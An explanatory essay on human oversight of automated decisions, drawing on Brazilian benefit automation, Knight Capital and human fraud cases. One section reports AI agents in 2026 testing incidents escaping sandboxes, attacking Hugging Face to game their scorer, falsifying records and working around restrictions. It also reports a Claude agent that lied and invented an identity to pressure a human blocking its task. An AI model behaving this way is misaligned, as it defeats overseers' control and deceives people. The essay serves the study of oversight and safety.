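# Human oversight of automated decisions: what it requires in practice

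## What human oversight of automated decisions means

Human oversight means that people monitor an automated decision system and step in when it goes wrong, to reduce harm from its decisions. Public agencies, employers, lenders and hospitals use such systems to settle benefit claims, sort job applicants, approve credit and read scans. Many of these organizations promise that a person remains involved.

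### A pension claim in Brazil

Josélia de Brito, a 55-year-old former sugarcane worker in northeastern Brazil, applied for her retirement benefit in February 2025 through the app of the National Social Security Institute (INSS). She cannot read, so her daughter files her claims. The app instantly refused the claim because the system listed her as a man, according to Rest of World's *Brazil’s AI-powered social security app is wrongly rejecting claims* (2025). Her recorded sex affected the claim because women in Brazil can retire younger than men.

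INSS's internal audit *Automação da Análise dos Requerimentos de Benefícios* (2026) describes how claims of this kind are processed. The claimant answers questions on a form and may attach documents. Software links the claim to government registers, chiefly the national record of jobs and contributions, and tags features that affect how the claim should be handled. A tool called Workflow then compares the combination of answers, attachments and tags with scenarios that INSS has set up beforehand. If the claim fits one, a script passes it to the benefits system for a decision, asks the claimant for more documents, or refuses the claim outright. The software then closes the task, possibly without any official having opened the file.

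A person could have stopped the error at several points. A clerk taking de Brito's claim in person would have seen that she was a woman. Someone could have corrected her record before she applied, or written the scenario so that doubtful claims went to an official. An official could have had to confirm the refusal before it took effect, or could have looked through the day's refusals and picked hers out. An appeal could also have corrected the error, though claimants wait 278 days on average for one. Instead, de Brito had a contact at the national confederation of agricultural workers, and her case went straight to INSS directors, who found and corrected the mistake. Her pension came through in March.

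INSS closed 543,419 claims automatically in the first half of 2025, across the six types of benefit in the audit, and refused 280,231 of them. The auditors examined 261 refusals and found that 110 were based on form answers that contradicted the claimant's attachments or the register. Some of those 110 people may not have been entitled to the benefit anyway, but an official reading the file would have had a reason to ask about the contradiction.

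### Why a fixed rule counts

An automated decision system is software, with or without AI, that makes a decision about a person or a transaction, or produces an output that in practice determines the decision. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system to make decisions, in this case INSS. The developer is Dataprev, a state-owned technology company.

The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), counts decisions made by predefined rules and programmed logic as automated, along with those made by trained models, which derive their rules from past cases. A rule used by INSS, Brazil's social security agency, shows why the definition should include both. The agency's application for urban maternity pay asks whether the claimant has taken leave from work, and answering "no" brings automatic refusal. Applicants could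 easily take the question to mean leaving work for good. Refusals on this ground rose from 7,064 in 2021 to 60,379 in 2022, and software alone issued 51,883 of the 2022 refusals, according to a government audit recounted in Nicolás and Sampaio's *Balancing efficiency and public interest* (2024). Anyone could have read this rule, unlike most trained models, but that protects applicants only if someone reads it and checks its effects.

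Capability is what a system can do, whether or not its deployer allows it. Delegated authority is what the deployer allows it to do without a person's approval. The maternity rule has almost no capability but a good deal of authority. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools and accounts, with little or no prompting between steps. It may be highly capable and still have no authority to make a payment.

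### Approving, watching and checking afterwards

Engineers and lawyers often speak of a human "in" or "on" the loop, but they disagree on which is which. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) instead ask whether the decision would have gone out if the person had done nothing.

A person overseeing automated decisions acts as a gate if a decision cannot take effect until they approve it. An official who must sign every refusal is a gate, even if signing has become routine. The person acts as a switch if decisions take effect by default but they can prevent them, for example, when refusals go out at five o'clock unless someone watching the queue holds one back. Other people review decisions only after they have taken effect. They might read a sample of last month's refusals and change the rule for next month's. They may also reopen an old case, but by then the claimant has already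 been refused.

Monitoring differs from later review in whether the person can still prevent harm, not in how much time has passed. Someone who reads a week's refusals before the agency releases them can still prevent harm, but someone who arrives ten minutes after a payment has stopped cannot. The same person may also oversee different decisions in different ways. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs its driver's confirmation to change lanes, sets a route that the driver may override, and brakes in an emergency faster than the driver could react. The driver can influence the braking only through settings chosen in advance.

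A reviewer is a person assigned to check individual decisions, whether as a gate, as a switch or later. An override is when the reviewer replaces the system's decision with a different one. Baum and Laux use "oversight" only for people who correct a process from outside, because a person who must sign a decision is part of how it gets made. Ordinary usage is looser, but their distinction matters in practice because an official who signs 200 refusals a day may need someone else to check their work.

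### When a recommendation is the decision

A deployer can require a person to approve decisions without giving that person any real control over them. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls this quasi-automation, meaning that the process is effectively automated and the person is only a rubber stamp. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca), he described somebody looking over a decision for three to five seconds. Part of his concern is legal, because rules that cover only fully automated decisions can stop applying once a person signs off.

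One of Wagner's cases is border control, where algorithms use booking records and social media data to select air passengers for a search, and police officers decide whether to carry it out. Officers may decline in theory, but Wagner thinks they hardly ever do, partly because each search also tests the algorithm and skipping one spoils the test. He adds that a European border guard has on average 12 seconds to judge whether a traveller is legitimate. The evidence is limited, because the 12-second figure describes border checks in general and the claim about officers rests on conversations with people who know the work, without a count of how often officers decline a search.

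His example of content moderators is stronger. They have a few seconds to review each image, are poorly paid and have no legal training, and another algorithm checks their answers for consistency.

EDPS also gives the example of the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, used to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, and often followed the score. EDPS proposes that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it were deciding alone and oversee it accordingly. EDPS does not conclude that every system that makes recommendations is an automated decision system.

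Wagner's signs that a person is only rubber-stamping automated decisions are little time, weak qualifications, poor support, missing information, work that makes the person adapt to the machine, heavy personal liability, and a record of almost never disagreeing. Although the last sign is the easiest to count, it is also the one most easily misread, because a reviewer should rarely disagree with a system that is nearly always right.

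### Four conditions for a person to be effective

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats the purpose of human oversight as reducing risk. It identifies four things a person needs to do this, and oversight is ineffective if any one of them is missing.

Causal power means that the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. Someone whose stop button doesn't work lacks this power, and so does a clerk who may add a note to a refusal when nobody acts on notes.

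Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would help. A reviewer who sees the word "refused", but neither the register entry nor the rule behind it, does not have this. INSS's auditors found that the records of automatically closed claims did not clearly show which criteria the software had applied, so a reviewer who had only the file would be in much the same position.

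The third requirement, self-control, is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through, which takes alertness as well as freedom. In the paper's example, a person monitors a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Oversight then fails even though the button works and the screens show everything.

A reviewer has fitting intentions when they want to do the job properly. A racist who reviews university admissions could override the system to push down applicants of colour it had ranked highly. Conflicting duties can cause the same damage without such malice, for example when a manager judges a reviewer by the number of files closed.

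Sterz and colleagues admit that "sufficient" and "fitting" are vague, but defend the vagueness because a factory robot and an admissions tool require different oversight powers. This makes the conditions more useful for ruling arrangements out than for approving them. An outsider can rule out an arrangement if reviewers cannot change a decision, but finding all four conditions more or less met does not show how many errors the reviewers catch.

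### The Dagstuhl framework

Two of the same researchers took part in a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, and contributed to the framework that grew out of it, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). The framework defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. The definition refers to AI, but it would also fit the maternity rule. Because oversight must be deliberate, someone has to assign it to named people, train them and give them a place in the organisation. The framework treats oversight as effective when it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a full set of reviewers and procedures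 does not count as success if as many people are hurt as before.

The framework divides the work into layers according to what people act on. In the real-time layer, people correct single outputs, as when a radiologist fixes an AI-written report on one patient. In the systemic layer, they look across many cases and change the system or the work around it. For example, a designer might notice that a model's accuracy is drifting and retrain it. In the compliance layer, they enforce legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining.

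De Brito needed the real-time layer of oversight, while the maternity refusals needed the systemic layer, because each refusal looked like a correct application of the rule and only the jump in the total revealed the fault. Few people at INSS were in a position to see it. Nicolás and Sampaio report that 12 of about 19,500 employees worked directly or indirectly on the automated system, and that a single official was responsible for the 348 comments staff had sent in about it by the end of 2022. Compliance pressure came from outside INSS, when Brazil's federal audit court gave it 180 days to prevent decisions that left no formal record in its task system (Correio da Manhã, 2025).

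Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

### Why watching is hard

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output and overlook evidence against it. It takes two forms. A reviewer may miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or may follow a wrong output although a document in the file contradicts it. Experiments have found the bias in experts as well as novices. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system is usually right, it is rational to attend to something else, so laziness is a poor explanation for the bias. They add that if nothing bad follows for a while, the habit becomes what psychologists call learned carelessness.

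In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers of systems such as chemical plants and flight decks automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is mostly to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Skills decay without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may no longer be good at controlling the process by hand. Yet taking over requires more skill than usual, because something has gone wrong. Operators also lose their knowledge of the process, since people build it by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

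People are also poor at monitoring. She cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can replace this constant watching, but someone still has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the deployer installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, the person who must judge those decisions has, in her words, "an impossible task".

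Not all of this applies to a benefits office. A plant operator may have only seconds to act, but a pension file can wait for days, so if a reviewer there has too little time, it is usually because the deployer chose not to allow more. The loss of skill applies almost unchanged. A caseworker who has stopped deciding claims will in time get worse at recognizing a wrong decision, and someone hired after automation may never have decided any claims. Bainbridge's remedies included regular periods of manual work and practice on simulators. She thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

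### The benefits-agency example

If a benefits agency's system decides 100,000 claims a year and gets 2% of them wrong, it makes 2,000 wrong decisions and 98,000 right ones.

The 2% is an assumption, and it is low compared with the error rate found in Brazil. The federal audit court found fault with 10.94% of INSS's automatic refusals from January to May 2024, according to Correio da Manhã. Folhapress reported that the minister in charge of the case said the volume of errors was above the acceptable maximum. If about half of automatic decisions are refusals, as in the first half of 2025, that comes to between five and six wrong refusals per 100 decisions, not counting wrong approvals. This conversion is rough because the periods differ and the mix of benefits may differ too.

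Suppose the imaginary agency has reviewers check every decision. Their catch rate is the share of the system's wrong decisions that they correct. At 60%, they correct 1,200 and leave 800 uncorrected. Their false override rate is the share of the system's right decisions that they change to wrong ones. At 1%, they introduce 980 new errors. The agency pays for 100,000 reviews and ends the year with 1,780 wrong decisions instead of 2,000. With a false override rate of 1.5%, the reviewers would introduce 1,470 errors and the total would be 2,270, more than the system made alone.

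A reviewer at this agency who made no mistakes would override 2% of decisions. At 40 files a day, that is about four overrides a week, with long runs of correct files in between. These conditions are close to those under which Bainbridge expected attention to fail. The override rate also can't show whether a reviewer is accurate, since someone who overrides 2% of decisions could be catching every error or overriding the wrong decisions.

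In practice, the agency would not know the figure of 2,000, but it can estimate it from an audit sample, a set of decisions that auditors select, usually at random, and carefully decide again. A sample of 1,000 would reveal about 20 errors. To measure the catch rate, the agency can place known wrong decisions, called seeded errors, among the real cases and count how many the reviewers notice.

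## Deciding what a system may decide alone

The imaginary benefits agency made its most important choice before anyone reviewed a claim, when it let the system refuse claims without an official's approval. It could instead have let the system approve clear cases and pass every other file to an official. The software would be just as accurate, but no claimant would lose money because of a refusal that no official had read.

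People who study AI risk disagree about how much a deployer can reduce harm by limiting what a system may decide alone. On the delegation view, harm comes from the authority people give a system, so limiting that authority limits the harm, and a deployer should concentrate on permissions and caps. Others hold the capability view, that the danger grows with what the system is able to do, because a capable system may not stay within its limits. A deployer who accepts this view will also want to know how the system behaves when it lacks permission for something it is trying to do.

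### The case for limiting authority

A program can hurt people only if somebody in an organisation gives it a way to act, such as an account it can pay from, a register it can write to or a connection to a market. Once it has that, it needs very little intelligence to do great harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme and the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software were both simple systems. Robodebt raised false welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income, and Horizon's faulty figures helped to convict innocent branch managers.

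Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, class AI with electricity and the internet. They reject treating it as a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. According to 4o4-ai's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they hold that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it rather than when they develop it, which gives organisations and lawmakers many places to intervene. If this account is right, a benefits agency can control a model without understanding its inner workings, because the agency still decides which actions the model's output may trigger.

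Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, and three co-authors drew a stricter conclusion in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025). They argued that the risk to people rises as users give an agent more control, and that nobody should build fully autonomous agents.

Security engineers have long followed the rule of least privilege, giving a program only the access its task requires. It is the first of ten principles for managing AI agents that Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out alongside the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They also concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

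### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, a program called SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges without a person approving them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how the router failed. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

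The fault was years old. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. A counter had stopped Power Peg from sending small orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused a yes/no setting that had once switched on Power Peg, and Knight meant to delete the old code at the same time. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

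Before the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting switched on the old code, which no longer had its counter and kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

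In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million. The trading also affected other investors, because the prices of 37 of the stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

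Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen gave no alerts, fell behind in heavy trading and did not display the limits, so viewers had to know them already. Knight also had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers looked for the fault with the router still running, and removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

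The losses nearly bankrupted Knight, and the SEC fined it $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Investors rescued the firm, which later merged with a rival, Getco, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*.

The delegation view explains nearly all of this. The router had no goals and could not learn. Knight had let it send any number of orders, and no automatic control compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. At that morning's average pace, the router would have passed $2 million in about a second. Knight knew how to build such a control, because one of its trading groups already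 had automatic shutdowns for some strategies.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. SEC investigators found that Knight fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

Knight's router never had to get past a restriction, because Knight allowed it to send orders. Although the case shows that wide authority is enough to cause a disaster, we can't conclude from it that narrow authority is enough for safety when a system can look for ways around its limits.

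### The case for worrying about capability

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is the best evidence that a system can exceed its authority. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It meant to keep the AI agents in the test isolated from the internet and, in most cases, from one another, but some of them found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

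Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from another organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents using the shared message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for a way to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have joined the attack mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some agents noted in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but took part anyway.

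These figures are approximate. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, lacked a small part of the record, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they considered often unreliable.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents can work around technical controls. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thought it might be the last such warning. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, disagreed. In the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she blames the company for "sidelining very basic engineering practices" and says that talk of autonomous machines excuses OpenAI while advertising how powerful its products are.

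OpenAI's own account supports much of Khlaaf's criticism. The models ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp what this meant, and testing then resumed. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came on 19 July, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began.

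Poor engineering only partly explains the break-in. OpenAI left the gaps, but the agents were also able to search for them, share what they found and try again. When OpenAI rebuilt the service that the agents had been misusing, the agents found new ways through it on the same day. Knight's router could have run alongside the same weaknesses for years without using them.

Anthropic, another AI developer, had a related problem. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and the connection was real. One case occurred in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

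The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) are milder. Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the United States. It had also exploited a basic software flaw and worked around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

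In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Filling in a web form takes little capability, so that case fits the delegation view, because the model had live access to a page where it could do harm. Working around a restriction fits the capability view better. Anthropic responded by reducing its models' authority. It cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

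A more capable system can also cause more harm without misbehaving, because people hand more work to a system that does it well. Agents appeal mainly because they need fewer instructions, so anyone who buys one already plans to delegate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that experts are especially prone to over-rely on AI in work slightly outside their expertise. Experienced programmers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do. The deployer still decides how much authority the system has, but the system's good record makes each extension of that authority look reasonable.

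The most serious warnings concern systems far more capable than these. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots", and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026).

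At the same event, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared people supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Both men argued that training rewards a system for scoring well, which is different from making it want what people want. The Hugging Face agents, which fixated on the scoring program, fit that description.

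Christiano also described a safety test in which a human blocked a Claude agent's task. The agent lied and invented a second identity to pressure that person. A human reviewer also limits what a system can do, and a capable system may be able to deceive the reviewer.

The three-year forecast is a judgement, and the incidents of 2026 support only part of it. Agents got past limits that their developers expected to hold, but the incidents do not show agents resisting a determined attempt to stop them, since OpenAI began shutting down the tests once it understood what was happening. Whether or not the forecast is right, a deployer needs to test any limit on a capable agent against the agent itself.

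### What the harm depends on

A rough formula makes it possible to compare the two views:

harm = harm from one wrong decision × error rate × number of decisions made before someone stops the system

The authority a deployer gives a system limits the harm one wrong decision can do, provided the system can't exceed that authority. If it can, the harm is limited only by what the system can access.

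The benefits agency decides about 1,900 claims a week and, at an error rate of 2%, gets about 38 of them wrong. If a badly worded question, like the one on INSS's maternity form, raised the error rate to 10%, the agency would make about 190 wrong decisions if someone noticed within a week, and about 5,000 if nobody noticed for six months. The harm depends on how soon someone notices, even when the system's authority and capability stay the same. It would also be much smaller if the system could only pass doubtful claims to an official, because an error would then cause delay and take up staff time.

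A more capable system usually has a lower error rate, a benefit that the delegation view tends to leave out. Better software might have detected the contradictions that INSS's auditors found between forms and attached documents.

However, the number of decisions tends to rise with capability. Suppose the agency buys a system that gets only 1% of claims wrong. Because the system is so accurate, the agency also lets it review existing benefits, which brings the total to 300,000 decisions a year. The system now makes 3,000 wrong decisions instead of 2,000, and some of them stop payments that people already live on.

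Staff can also take longer to notice a capable system's mistakes, because they relax when errors are rare and because an agent may hide what it has done. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the records it examined.

A system's capability matters most to whether its limits hold. A system that follows fixed rules gets past a limit only by accident, so a deployer can set the limit, test it once after each change and mostly rely on it. An agent that can write code and try many routes is more likely to get through any weakness in the limit. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company now runs a program that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them before they take effect and alerts a person. Anthropic found no recent case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox tooling, but models did exploit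 mistakes in how staff had set it up.

The delegation view is therefore nearly complete for rule-based software and for models that only produce a score. For agents, authority is still what a deployer can control most directly, and it should still come first. But the deployer has to judge that authority by the accounts and connections the agent could use, because the agent may not follow an instruction to leave them alone.

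### The two triggers in the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the main duties for an AI system depend on its use. The Act lists sensitive purposes, including recruitment, credit scoring, access to public benefits, policing and border control. A system intended for one of these purposes normally counts as high-risk, however simple the model is. Systems that do not materially influence a decision, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, do not count as high-risk unless they profile people.

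For general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, the Act's stricter duties depend on capability, measured roughly by the amount of computation used in training. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). Its developer must then test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the classification, and the European Commission can add models that fall below the threshold.

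The use trigger covers a small model that ranks job applicants, which no compute threshold would catch, while the compute trigger covers a powerful model before anyone has decided what to use it for. If an agency built its claims system on a very large general-purpose model, both triggers would apply. The model's developer would be responsible for the model, and other duties would apply to the system and its use.

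Both triggers can miss simple software with wide authority. The Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. It would exclude Knight's router, and probably also the maternity rule if an EU country adopted it, even though access to benefits is on the list. Other laws may apply to such programs, but a deployer that judges risk only by the Act will overlook systems like the one that caused the damage at Knight.

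Training compute is also an imperfect measure of capability, since a model can do more when given more time to reason in use. OpenAI reported that the agents behind the Hugging Face incident used an extremely large amount of reasoning effort, which a count of training operations leaves out. The Act also exempts most research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the model mainly responsible for the break-in was for internal use only.

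### Questions to answer before delegating

A deployer should set a system's authority separately for each kind of decision it makes. The benefits agency's software approves claims, refuses them, requests documents and perhaps suspends payments, and the case for letting it act alone is different for each.

The agency should ask whether it can undo a wrong decision, and what would happen to the person in the meantime. If it wrongly refuses a claim, it can pay the arrears later, but that won't reverse an eviction that took place while the claimant waited. Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake, but the losses nearly destroyed it. When a decision is hard to reverse, the system can often take a smaller step, such as holding a suspicious payment for two days and sending the file to an official instead of ending the claim.

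Assessments of severity should use the worst plausible case, because an average hides it. A month without a pension may inconvenience one claimant and leave another hungry, and the system may have no information that distinguishes them. This is one reason to let software approve claims alone but not refuse them. Wrong approvals also harm claimants if the agency later demands the money back. For an AI agent, the worst case should include everything it could reach if its limits failed.

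Volume matters mainly because a system can make many decisions before anyone notices a fault. If the benefits agency checks its figures once a month, the system makes more than 8,000 decisions between checks. The agency should be able to name the person who would notice a fault and the figure that would reveal it. It can also set a limit that works without anyone watching, such as pausing automatic refusals when they reach one and a half times their usual number. Refusals under INSS's maternity rule rose more than eightfold in a year, so even a crude limit like this would have drawn attention to them. The limit must be able to stop the system, which the $2 million limit at Knight could not do.

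Some decisions are easier to check than others. An official can compare a claimant's recorded sex with an identity document in a minute. No document can confirm a prediction that someone will commit fraud, and the agency may learn whether it was right only after an investigation, if at all. When checking a decision takes as long as making it, busy officials will be tempted to stop checking. The agency should give a system that makes hard-to-check decisions little authority at first, and extend it only after comparing a good number of those decisions with what turned out to be true.

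Finally, the agency should ask who can contest the result, and whether that person will know about it. A refused claimant is told of the refusal, but a job applicant whom software has ranked 400th may never learn that it ranked anyone, and someone who was wrongly approved has little reason to complain. If the people affected cannot see a decision, the deployer loses its easiest source of information about errors and has to find them itself. Objections also have to reach someone who can change the outcome while the change would still be useful. Josélia de Brito reached such a person through a personal contact, but an ordinary appeal at INSS takes months.

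## Comparing the system with careless and dishonest human decision-makers

If the benefits agency switched off its software, officials would have to decide its 100,000 claims a year, and they would get some wrong. Whether the system's 2,000 errors are too many depends partly on how well those officials would do.

People fail in ways that call for different remedies. A negligent official does not do the work, for example by signing a file without reading it. A dishonest official decides for a reason that has nothing to do with the claim, usually money. Honest and careful officials can also be inconsistent, reaching different answers on the same file.

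### Affidavits that nobody read

In many American states, a lender must go to court to take a home from a borrower who has stopped paying. The lender files an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an employee confirms the facts of the loan from personal knowledge of the records. When millions of borrowers fell behind after 2007, mortgage companies produced these statements in bulk, a practice that became known as robo-signing. Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one per minute of his working day.

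The practice came to public attention in autumn 2010 through a lawsuit in Maine, according to the Center for Responsible Lending's *Rampant, Pervasive Fraud*. A homeowner's lawyer there had questioned Stephan under oath. State attorneys general began investigating that October. The large mortgage banks soon acknowledged that people had signed thousands of affidavits without checking them, and several paused foreclosures, according to the State of Connecticut. Nobody has established when the practice began.

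In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments on home loans, agreed to a $25 billion settlement. The U.S. Department of Justice called it the largest civil settlement that federal and state governments had jointly obtained. About $17 billion was to go toward relief for homeowners, according to HousingWire. The settlement also covered other abuses, including what HUD, the federal housing department, called deceptive offers to modify loans. Kim (2012), in *Feds Announce $25B Foreclosure Abuse Deal*, reported that about 750,000 borrowers would share $1.5 billion. That is about $2,000 each, very little for anyone who had wrongly lost a house.

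Hardly anyone went to prison. Lorraine Brown, an executive at the document company DocX, received five years in 2013, but for dishonesty rather than carelessness, because her staff had forged signatures on more than a million documents. Companies paid penalties for the unread affidavits, but most of the signers did not. The banks' admissions also don't establish how many affidavits were false. Many of the borrowers had probably missed their payments, so a large share of the unread statements may have been true.

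Courts can be careless in the same way when they have too much to read. A creditor can win a default judgment when the other side never responds, and in Los Angeles, companies that buy unpaid consumer debts request up to 30,000 of these judgments a year. Court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements, in files that average about 55 pages. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had three trained law students check each of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that the court should have refused 4% outright and reduced the award in 10%, while 32% contained errors that the company should have corrected before judgment. About half of the sample was chosen only because a company had requested judgment, and the court had eventually granted all of those requests.

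The 4% error rate is a useful benchmark because it comes from trained people doing routine work under ordinary pressure. It is twice that of the imaginary benefits agency's software, but the decisions are different. The sample is also small, with 188 cases from one court, and the debtor rarely turns up to argue in such cases.

### The judge who approved every client

Eric Conn was a lawyer in eastern Kentucky who represented people claiming disability benefits from the US Social Security Administration. If the agency refuses a claim, the claimant can take it to an administrative law judge, an agency official who hears the case from the beginning. David Daugherty was one of these judges, based in Huntington, West Virginia.

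The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Social Security Administrative Law Judge Sentenced to Four Years in Prison* describes the scheme that Daugherty and Conn ran from 2004 to 2011. Daugherty searched for Conn's pending cases and reassigned them to himself. Each month he told Conn which ones he would decide and whether he needed evidence of a physical or a mental disability. He then approved every claim, sometimes without a hearing. Conn paid him about $8,000 a month in cash. The payments totaled more than $609,000 for about 3,149 cases, or about $193 a case. The decisions committed the agency to more than $550 million in lifetime benefits.

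Conn's office produced the medical evidence in bulk. Staff filled in the forms before the doctors saw them, using 15 versions for physical disabilities and five for mental ones, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *HSGAC Senators Release Social Security Disability Fraud Report* (2013). Investigators found 97 forms that described identical limitations. Alfred Adkins, a psychologist, took almost $200,000 to sign forms he had not read, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Clinical Psychologist Sentenced to 25 Years in Prison*.

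The agency could have used its own figures to catch Daugherty much earlier. He awarded benefits to 8,413 people between 2005 and mid-2011, about 1,200 a year, and both the number and the proportion of approvals were unusually high. Instead, employees of the agency had to report him. Once the story was public, Conn and Charlie Andrus, the chief judge of Daugherty's office, tried to get a suspected informant fired. Conn also hired a company to shred about 12 tonnes of documents.

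Conn cut off his ankle monitor and fled to Honduras before his first sentencing. His prison terms came to 27 years, according to the Social Security Administration Office of Inspector General's *Former Kentucky Attorney Involved in Social Security Disability Fraud Scheme Sentenced* (2018). Adkins, who had gone to trial, got 25 years, and Andrus got six months. Daugherty got four years, the maximum for the charges he had admitted, according to the ABA Journal's *Former Social Security judge, 81, gets prison time*. He died in prison at 83, according to the West Virginia Record's *Former Social Security judge involved in Conn scam dies in prison*.

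It was much harder to put things right for Conn's clients. A bribe does not prove that the person who received the benefit was healthy, and the senators did not try to decide which awards were correct. In 2015 the agency's inspector general referred the cases for new hearings. The Social Security Administration's *Implementation of the Hicks Acquiescence Ruling (Sixth Circuit)* (2020) explains that the judges disregarded evidence the inspector general suspected was fraudulent, and the claimants had no chance to argue that it was genuine. About 1,700 people had these hearings and roughly half lost their benefits, according to Louisville Public Media (2023).

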